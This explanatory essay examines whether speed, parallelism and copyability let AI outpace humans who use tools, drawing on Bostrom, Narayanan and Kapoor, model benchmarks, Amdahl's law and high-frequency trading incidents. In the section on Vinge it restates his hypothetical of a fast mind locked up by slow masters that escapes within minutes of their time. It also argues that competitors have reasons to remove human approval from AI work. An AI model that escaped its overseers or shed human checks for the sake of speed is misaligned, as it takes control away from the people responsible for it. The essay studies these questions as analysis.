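# Speed, parallelism and copyability as advantages of AI over humans who use tools

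## The argument and the terms it uses

Speed, parallelism and copyability are advantages that an AI system may have over people, including people who use AI as a tool. The argument is that an AI with no better judgment than a person could still outpace people decisively, because it thinks faster, can run as many simultaneous copies and costs little to copy. If a person uses the same AI but must approve each of its steps, the two work at a human pace.

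Suppose an airline cancels a day of flights and receives 10,000 refund requests. An AI assistant drafts each decision, and a clerk takes one minute to read the case and approve the draft. The clerk needs 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks, however quickly the assistant drafts. A hundred copies of the assistant, deciding the cases without the clerk at half a minute per case, would finish in 50 minutes. If the clerk would have approved every draft anyway, the decisions would be just as good. A hundred clerks with a hundred assistants could finish in 100 minutes, but only if the airline could find and train that many clerks the same day.

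The better-known worry about advanced AI is that it will become far more intelligent than any human. The argument from speed and number does not need that assumption, so it could hold even if superhuman intelligence is impossible. The argument's most prominent critics are Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

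### Models, tokens and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It learns most of its skills through training instead of having developers program them by hand. Developers expose it to huge quantities of text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units whenever the output is wrong. The numbers that record these strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has that file, the software to run it and enough suitable computers has the model, including whatever it learned.

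Running a trained model to get output is called inference. For example, a chatbot performs inference when someone asks it to plan a trip and it returns an itinerary. The model can use the geography it learned in training for as many requests as the available computers can handle, without learning it again.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a common word or part of a longer one. A typical model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Tokens per second is therefore a measure of how fast a single running copy works, though only a rough one because some answers take many more tokens than others. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This can improve the answer, but it takes more time and computing power. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this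 with a riddle about something dark that stays dry until it drowns. A model without such reasoning answers "a sugar cube". A reasoning model's chain of thought goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before the model gives the correct answer, a coffee bean.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, with tools such as a web browser or a store of notes. A program that receives a bug report, finds the fault, edits the code and tests the repair is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers one question at a time hardly counts as one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than a hundred participants, adds to its definition that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents and works with little or no human oversight. Both features matter here because delegation lets a workforce of agents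 grow without a person assigning the work, and the argument is about the pace of the person who would otherwise oversee it.

### The tool-augmented human

Showing that a computer beats an unaided person at something is easy, since pocket calculators did so decades ago. It is harder to beat a tool-augmented human, meaning a person, team or institution working with the best available tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this baseline because they care about power rather than the intelligence others talk about.

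Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition across species and can't be measured on a single scale. Power is easier to trace through history. Human biology has changed little since ancestral times, but modern people can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. In a sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. If human power comes from tools, comparing AI with humans without their tools leaves out most of what people can do.

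In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of human brains and notes that every invention first had to pass through a human intellect. But he too lists notepads and spreadsheets among the ways to raise a person's effective intelligence, and peer review and the patent system among the ways to raise a society's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call power. So part of the disagreement is about words, and the rest is about whether a tool's abilities should count toward the person who holds it.

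If the humans in the comparison can use AI too, the argument from speed and number becomes harder to make. A better model does not automatically put people further behind, because they can use it as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. In the simplest version, both sides have identical AI, and the only difference is that one side includes a person. AI acting alone then does better only where the person's participation hurts the result more than it helps.

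Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are such cases. In chess, they write, the human in a human-and-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they predict that few real-world cognitive tasks will be like chess. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) maintained that AI amplifies people and that the two together may reach what he calls "co-superintelligence". He added that this framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

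### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In the 2009 essay Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a machine with general abilities that would far surpass even the ablest people at every kind of thinking that matters. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, divides the idea into three forms, and contributors to the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, have condensed his definitions:

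- A speed superintelligence can do "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", as Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, words it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects. Its "overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips" that of every cognitive system in existence today, according to Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*.
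- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the definition that Pablo and Leo give in *Quality superintelligence*.

In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) compares forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes, which correspond roughly to speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Grace finds the collective form an awkward fit, because combining many intellects seems to her more like a way of becoming faster or better than a separate kind of excellence.

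She also gives an example that separates the effect of working faster from the effect of having more people. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one would. More people help when a job can be divided among them, but a quick lookup can hardly be divided.

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence use different baselines. He compares speed and quality superintelligence with a typical human mind without tools, but collective superintelligence with any current cognitive system. That includes today's companies and governments if they count as collective intelligences, as Grace is inclined to think. A machine could therefore be a speed superintelligence and still be outperformed by a well-equipped firm, so meeting that definition is not enough to show that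 AI would outpace humans who use tools.

The argument from speed and number draws on the speed and collective forms of superintelligence and sets quality aside. This is a simplification because, in Grace's summary, Bostrom holds that each form could eventually lead to the others. A very fast system, for example, might work out how to build a cleverer one. Leaving quality out keeps the claim modest and lets us ask what speed and number would do by themselves.

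### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. AI has higher serial speed than people. Serial speed is how fast one reasoner gets through a chain of steps in which each depends on the last.
2. Many copies of an AI system can work on one job at the same time. This is parallelism.
3. A trained system can be duplicated exactly, at little cost and without new training. This is copyability.
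4. A person who must take part in the work sets the pace of a human-plus-tool team.
5. Enough valuable or contested tasks reward speed and number. A task is contested when somebody else is after the same prize, or is trying to prevent the result.

The conclusion is that AI acting without that person outpaces tool-using humans, even if its judgment is only equal to theirs.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Parallelism concerns how work is divided, while copyability concerns where the workers come from. People in a large company also work in parallel, but the company cannot duplicate its best engineer. Each new employee has had about twenty years of upbringing and schooling and still has to learn the job, whereas a copied machine intellect, as Bostrom observed in 2009, can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated.

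The first three premises would nearly be enough to show that AI has an advantage over an unaided person, but they show little about a tool-augmented human, who can run the same fast copies. Premise 4 is needed to show that AI acting alone has an advantage over that human, and the size of the advantage depends on what "must take part" means. The strictest reading is a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to review and approve every AI decision or action. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an extreme model of control that throws away much of the benefit of automation in most settings. They distinguish it from human oversight in general, which also includes audits, monitoring and automatic stops. For example, a manager who reads a weekly report on the refund assistant oversees it without delaying refunds.

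The two camps are closer than one might expect on whether people slow things down. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. He concluded that a human bottleneck will remain, and he welcomed it as essential for staying in control. In his view, people need not be in the loop on every task, as long as the whole process has enough points at which they can oversee it. Someone who accepts the argument from speed and number would think competitors will always have a reason to remove that bottleneck.

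"Equal judgment" is an assumption made for the sake of argument. It means that the AI is as likely as a human with tools to choose well on any single decision. If the AI's judgment were worse, its speed and copies would also multiply its mistakes.

The normal-technology objection to premise 5 is that most areas of work require neither high-speed sequential calculation nor fast reactions, so human slowness doesn't matter there. In the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system.

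## Thinking speed, reaction time and throughput

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the response to it. An automatic shutdown system in a nuclear reactor can respond to a dangerous reading in a fraction of a second, but it hardly thinks at all. Engineers did the thinking over years, and the system only compares each reading with a limit they chose. Serial speed matters in work like a long proof, where the steps must be done in order. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time. A tax office may take three months over each return and still finish a million returns a month, because thousands of clerks work there.

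A fast reaction is therefore poor evidence of fast thought. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. The company can respond as quickly as an individual because an employee is there to step in. But the company as a whole solves no problem at that moment, because its managers did the thinking months or years earlier, when they set up the procedures and incentives. Trading firms similarly write a strategy in advance and let a machine carry it out in microseconds.

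Current AI models often write quickly but are slow to start answering. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, produces about 54 tokens per second at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That is faster than any person writes. But the model writes out its chain of thought first, so the first token of the answer takes 214 seconds to arrive, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A colleague at the next desk would often reply sooner. At its lowest setting, the model thinks much less before answering, and the wait falls to about 2.5 seconds.

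In the argument from speed and number, premise 1 is about serial speed, and premises 2 and 3 are mostly about throughput. Reaction time matters mainly in competitive tasks where the first to respond wins.

### Why chip speed is not thinking speed

The best-known figures on machine speed come from Bostrom's book. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals between components travel about two million times faster. Bostrom gets the first figure by dividing a processor's clock rate, about two billion cycles per second, by a neuron's peak firing rate, about 200 per second. For the second, he compares the speed of light with the speed of impulses in nerve fibres, which is up to 120 metres per second. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, assumes 75 metres per second and calculates that signals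 travel four million times faster in computers.

Neither number is a ratio of thinking speeds, because a processor does so little in one cycle. At 54 tokens per second, a model takes about 19 milliseconds per token. In that time, a chip running at two billion cycles per second goes through about 37 million cycles, while a neuron at its peak rate would fire about four times. The chip spends its cycles fetching the model's weights from memory and passing data through dozens of layers of processing units, where each layer needs the output of the one before. It must finish this work before it can start on the next token. The chip's ten-million-fold speed advantage over a neuron therefore nearly disappears if one token counts as about as much thought as a few firings of a neuron. Nobody knows whether that equivalence is right, but without one we can't use the ratio of component speeds to estimate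 the ratio of thinking speeds.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* cites a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard for the claim that a brain cannot rapidly perform any computation that needs more than 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this limit with billions of neurons working at once. A person who recognises a face in half a second has used at most about a hundred slow steps, whereas a machine may use many millions of fast ones.

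*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more careful version of the comparison. It argues that even if the work of a single neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement presents this as a point about what physics allows, and explicitly not as a prediction of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. The 1,000 operations also leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The estimate therefore applies to how fast machines might become, not to the speed of current models, and reaching that speed would require finding a program that does the brain's work in so few sequential steps.

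Engineers have narrowed some of the gap between the speed of chips and the speed of the models that run on them. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 23 times the speed of the median provider, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model nearly 7 times faster than GPU clouds* (2026). The model was the same, so the difference came from the hardware and the software that ran it, and people have no comparable way to speed up their serial thinking.

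### How fast people are

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that the rate can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

The simplest calculation of human throughput uses an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is a string of random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

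Fingers do not seem to be the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so a competitor who memorises it in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in activities as different as memorising playing cards (18 bits per second) and playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally (10). Their full list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

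Reaction time also depends on the amount of information. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts the psychologist William Hick's 1952 finding that people's reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. At the 5 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for such experiments, each doubling of the number of options adds about a fifth of a second. People therefore take longer to pick the right button out of sixteen than to brake for a red light.

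Conscious thought also runs in series, which matters more for the argument. Zheng and Meister point out that when two tasks compete, people have to delay one of them, and that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time. The eye's receptors handle more than a billion bits per second in parallel, but a person can't make up for slow thinking by thinking a hundred thoughts at once.

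Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for *The New York Times*, objected that the 10-bit figure leaves out the unconscious control the body needs to stand and walk. Zheng and Meister exclude this control by design. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, their measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The estimated rate also depends on the unit of analysis. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

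A bigger problem for comparisons with AI is that the measure counts decisions and ignores the thinking behind them. A judge who deliberates for a week and then chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" has produced at most one bit. Zheng and Meister's figure measures the throughput of one person's behaviour, so it is a good guide to how fast somebody can type, steer or click, but not to how fast they can work out a difficult problem.

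### How fast models are

Text output allows a rough comparison between people and models. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens per second are about 40 words per second, or twenty times the typist's rate. At Zheng and Meister's one bit per character, that is about 200 bits per second. A smaller OpenAI model reached more than 1,000 tokens per second in February 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is up to 14 times the standard speed and about 280 times the typist's, but only selected customers could use it at first.

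Zheng and Meister predicted machines with cognition at kilobits per second and advised people to stay out of the machines' way. They based the prediction on the growth of computing power, which has the same weakness as the comparison of chips with neurons. Calculated the same way as the typist's rate, 750 tokens per second is already about 2.8 kilobits per second, but a lot of the text a reasoning model produces is working that the user doesn't need.

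A model that produces tokens faster can still take longer to finish a task if it produces more of them. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, runs at 62 tokens per second, slightly faster than GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model produced 110 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' test suite, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 60 million. At those speeds, Fable 5.1 would take nearly 60% longer to finish the suite.

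Time per task is a better measure. The highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, takes 41.5 minutes per task. The shortest time in the company's *Comparison of Models* is 0.6 minutes, for GPT-6 Luna at its low setting. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the tokens a model produces by its output speed, so they exclude time spent waiting for other programs. Determining whether people or models are faster would also require human times for the same tasks.

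OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks from professional work, makes that comparison possible. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures make GPT-6 Astra about 2.4 times as fast as a skilled person, which is far less than twenty times, let alone ten million.

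Even 2.4 needs some discounting. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, notes that the 75-minute figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a simulation of delays on a subset of tasks that can run offline, and that the 65.7% is a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself and found a partial score of about 63%, but the model completed only 27% of the tasks in full. Combined with OpenAI's 75 minutes, that rate means the model needs more than four and a half hours of work for each task it completes, which is slower than the person. GPT-6 Astra should do better, but a comparison of speed has to count finished work, because otherwise a model could appear fast by abandoning tasks early.

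*OSWorld-Human* (June 2025) reported that an AI agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs of a document, which takes a typical computer user under 30 seconds. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang traced much of the delay to the model calls behind each action, which took 20 to 30 seconds per step. An agent that pauses that long before every click reacts slowly, even if it writes quickly between pauses. The delay matters most on short tasks that a person can do without thinking, and less on a job that would take a person an hour and a half.

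### Vinge's fast dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that thinking a thousand or a million times faster than people would be the most important kind of superhuman intelligence for a model to have. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more profound, close to what Bostrom later called quality superintelligence.

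The dog example illustrates that speed cannot make up for every lack of ability. A mind that cannot form the idea of a prime number will not find a proof about primes by running faster. The same applies to current AI models when they fail because they lack an ability rather than time. Running GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times the speed would make it fail OSWorld 2.0 tasks sooner, and would turn those failures into successes only if the model could use the time saved to find and fix its mistakes.

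But the argument from speed and number assumes judgment equal to a person's. A fast human-level mind differs from a fast dog's mind because it can do whatever a person could do with enough time. Speed therefore helps only with tasks that a person would eventually manage. If a competent engineer would find the fault in a program after three weeks, a mind of the same ability running a hundred times faster would find it in about five hours.

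Vinge took weak superhumanity seriously as a danger. In the same essay, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner are about a minute and a half for the masters. The prisoner needs no better judgment than ours to escape, so the passage is one of the earlier statements of the argument from speed.

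### Amdahl's law

The captive in Vinge's story only thinks, but most jobs also include parts that faster thinking does not shorten, such as waiting for a delivery or a colleague's signature. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job when only some parts get faster.

Take a job that lasts one unit of time. Let f be the share of that time that goes on work we can speed up, and let s be the factor by which we speed it up. The rest of the job, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The accelerated part now takes f/s. The new total is therefore (1 − f) + f/s, and the speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new:

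S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

OpenAI lists repairing computer outages among the uses of its Ultrafast mode and says its engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment. Suppose an outage lasts 60 minutes, of which 54 minutes are spent reading logs and finding the fault and 6 on an engineer's decision to deploy the repair, so f is 0.9. If AI does the analysis 50 times faster, the 54 minutes shrink to about 65 seconds, and the outage lasts a little over 7 minutes. This matches the formula, which gives a speedup of 1 / (0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. However large s is, the engineer's 6 minutes remain, so the repair can't be more than 10 times faster.

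In general the limit is 1 / (1 − f), and for most values of f the job gets close to it quickly:

| Share of the job sped up (f) | Whole job at s = 10 | Whole job at s = 50 | Limit for any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 47.7 | 1,000 |

This makes Bostrom's ratios less important than they look. With f at 0.9, increasing thinking speed from 50 times to ten million times shortens the outage only from about 7 minutes to 6. A much smaller change in f has a larger effect. At s = 50, raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the whole job about four times faster. So people who expect fast AI to far outpace humans and people who expect it to fit into ordinary life disagree mainly about f, which is close to 1 for a proof and close to 0 for a trial that follows patients for five years.

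The law assumes that a faster worker goes through the same steps as a slower one, which is often false. A scientist who can think through a thousand designs in a morning may run one well-chosen experiment instead of ten, which shrinks the slow part of the job as well. The value of f measured in today's offices and laboratories may therefore change. But anyone who expects f to rise has to explain which steps will disappear, not just point to faster chips.

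Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single job can finish, but throughput can grow well past that limit. While an AI agent waits 6 minutes for an engineer, it can analyse another outage. At about 65 seconds per analysis, it can keep five engineers busy on different failures, although no single repair finishes any sooner.

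## High-frequency trading, where machines react faster than people

High-frequency trading firms run programs that send, change and cancel orders on stock exchanges within microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to press a button when a light comes on. Nobody can approve each order at that speed, so electronic markets are the clearest working example of machines that react faster than people and act without a human in the loop. Trading in most major markets is now almost entirely electronic, but people on trading floors still handled the large majority of transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

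### How a fast firm takes a stale quote

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy or sell each share at a stated price. Many of these offers, or quotes, come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread. A quote becomes stale when news changes what the share is worth and the market maker has not yet updated or withdrawn the quote.

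Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100 each. A race for this quote goes as follows:

1. The price of futures on the same index jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05, but the quote still stands at $100.
2. The news reaches the computers of several trading firms at almost the same moment. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the quote, and the other firms' programs send orders to buy at $100.
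3. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gets shares worth $100,050 for $100,000. The market maker and the slower buyers each get a message that they were too late.

Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The winner has no extra information and its program has little to compute, so winning depends almost entirely on reaction time. Firms compete by building microwave links between cities, putting their algorithms directly into hardware and renting space next to the exchange's computers.

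Market makers expect to lose some of these races. They widen their spreads to cover the losses, so everyone who trades with them gets a worse price.

### How long the races last and what they cost

The usual trading records show only the orders that changed the exchange's list. They leave out failed attempts to take a quote, so researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina and his co-authors used the London Stock Exchange's complete message record, which includes the failed attempts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority obtained the record under its legal powers. It contains about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and covers the 350 largest companies on the exchange.

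Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. They set this limit by adding the time the exchange needed to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they found in the data, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

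"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found that firms raced to act on the same trading opportunity an average of 537 times per day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, or about once per minute. The winner beat the first loser by a median of 46 microseconds, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of tiny random delays inside the exchange's systems. The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds per day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for most of the losses.

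The average race was worth about £2, but the total is large. Profits from the races came to 0.53 basis points of the trading that took place outside them, or £53 on every £1 million. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to be able to trade at once, by 17%. They put the sum at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under their other assumptions. It leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, and the data are now eleven years old.

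A trading machine can react more than 5,000 times faster than a person, but Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement can ignore the money it makes from that speed. Large investors can't ignore it, though the sum is modest for such a large difference in speed.

### Why competition does not end the race

Competition normally eliminates easy profits. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that it cannot do so here because exchanges accept orders continuously and process them one at a time. Even if every firm had identical equipment and saw the news at the same instant, one message would still come first, and its sender would get all the profit.

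Budish, Cramton and Shim's evidence comes from two products that track the S&P 500, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, summarises their findings for 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute or an hour, but the correlation broke down completely over a millisecond. As firms got faster over those years, gaps between the prices lasted for much less time, but they did not disappear. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that exploiting the gaps between these two products alone was worth about $75 million a year.

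Their remedy is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. In the example above, the market maker would nearly always have time to cancel. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived during a particular 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. If the quote were still there when the interval ended, the firms that wanted it would have to compete on price instead of speed, which would push the price up towards $100.05.

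A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react, so batch auctions would leave the fast part of the market to algorithms but remove most of the reward for making them faster. In a submission to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer to trade larger amounts.

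### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to hedge shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the passages of the report that TraderPlanet quotes. People made this decision but left the selling to an algorithm that aimed for 9% of trading volume. The weakness of such a rule is that it sells faster whenever others trade more, even if they are trying to get out of the market.

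FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the next few minutes. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures fell by about 3%. High-frequency firms then began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their holdings grew by only about 200, so they absorbed almost none of the selling. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

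During the flash crash, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. Market makers have to quote prices continuously, and some meet this duty with placeholder quotes at prices they never expect anyone to accept. When the serious quotes disappeared, programs traded at the placeholder prices. A human trader would have been very unlikely to sell a share in a large company for a penny. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) reported that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades.

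CME, the company that runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on a single seller. In its response, which the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces, CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% while the algorithm was selling. It also argued that the market was already deteriorating. Whatever started the fall, no person could have followed the high-frequency firms' trading in those 14 seconds, let alone stepped in.

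### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one server was running outdated code. The main source is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A code change in 2005 had left the function unable to detect when an order was complete, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled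 them.

In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 per second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

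Both 45 minutes and an hour and a half are long enough for a person to act. Knight's employees failed because they didn't understand what the machine was doing, and it traded so fast that every minute of confusion was expensive. The SEC faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

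### Circuit breakers and speed bumps

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when a price moves too far too quickly. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges tried one for individual shares. It stopped trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if the price had risen or fallen by 10% or more within the previous five. Gordon reported that about 30 of these stocks had fallen that far on May 6. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the regulators' staff, who argued that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. Five minutes is enough for a person to look at the news and decide whether a price makes sense. The five-second pause in Chicago was probably too short for that, but it seems to have worked anyway.

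A speed bump is a delay, often of less than a thousandth of a second, that an exchange adds to incoming orders. It is far too short to let people catch up with machines. Delaying every message equally would not change who wins, because the messages would arrive in the same order as before, so a speed bump protects market makers only if some messages, such as their cancellations, are exempt. If an exchange delayed orders to buy by 350 microseconds but did not delay cancellations, a market maker whose cancellation arrived 200 microseconds after the fastest rival's order would still cancel its quote in time. Without the speed bump, a market maker that far behind would have lost nearly every race in the London data. Aquilina and colleagues list speed-bump proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, but note that regulators have reached no broad consensus on what to do about latency arbitrage.

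With both devices, people choose a rule in advance and a machine applies it. This lets them control events too fast for them to follow, if they foresaw the kind of trouble that occurs. Knight's $2 million limit would have been such a rule if anyone had connected it.

### Traders that learn their own strategies

The programs in latency races mostly follow rules that people wrote. A program that learned its own strategy could also take over the slower work of deciding what to buy and at what price. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when such a program would earn more than human traders.

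In the model, everyone trades a single asset of uncertain value. Each human trader gets a private signal about that value, such as an impression from talking to a company's managers. The AI traders get no signal, so they can profit only from what the price reveals about other people's information. They learn by trial and error how much to buy at each price. Some humans trade on their own signal and ignore what prices reveal, while others also reason about how everyone else, including the AI, will behave. A last group trades at random.

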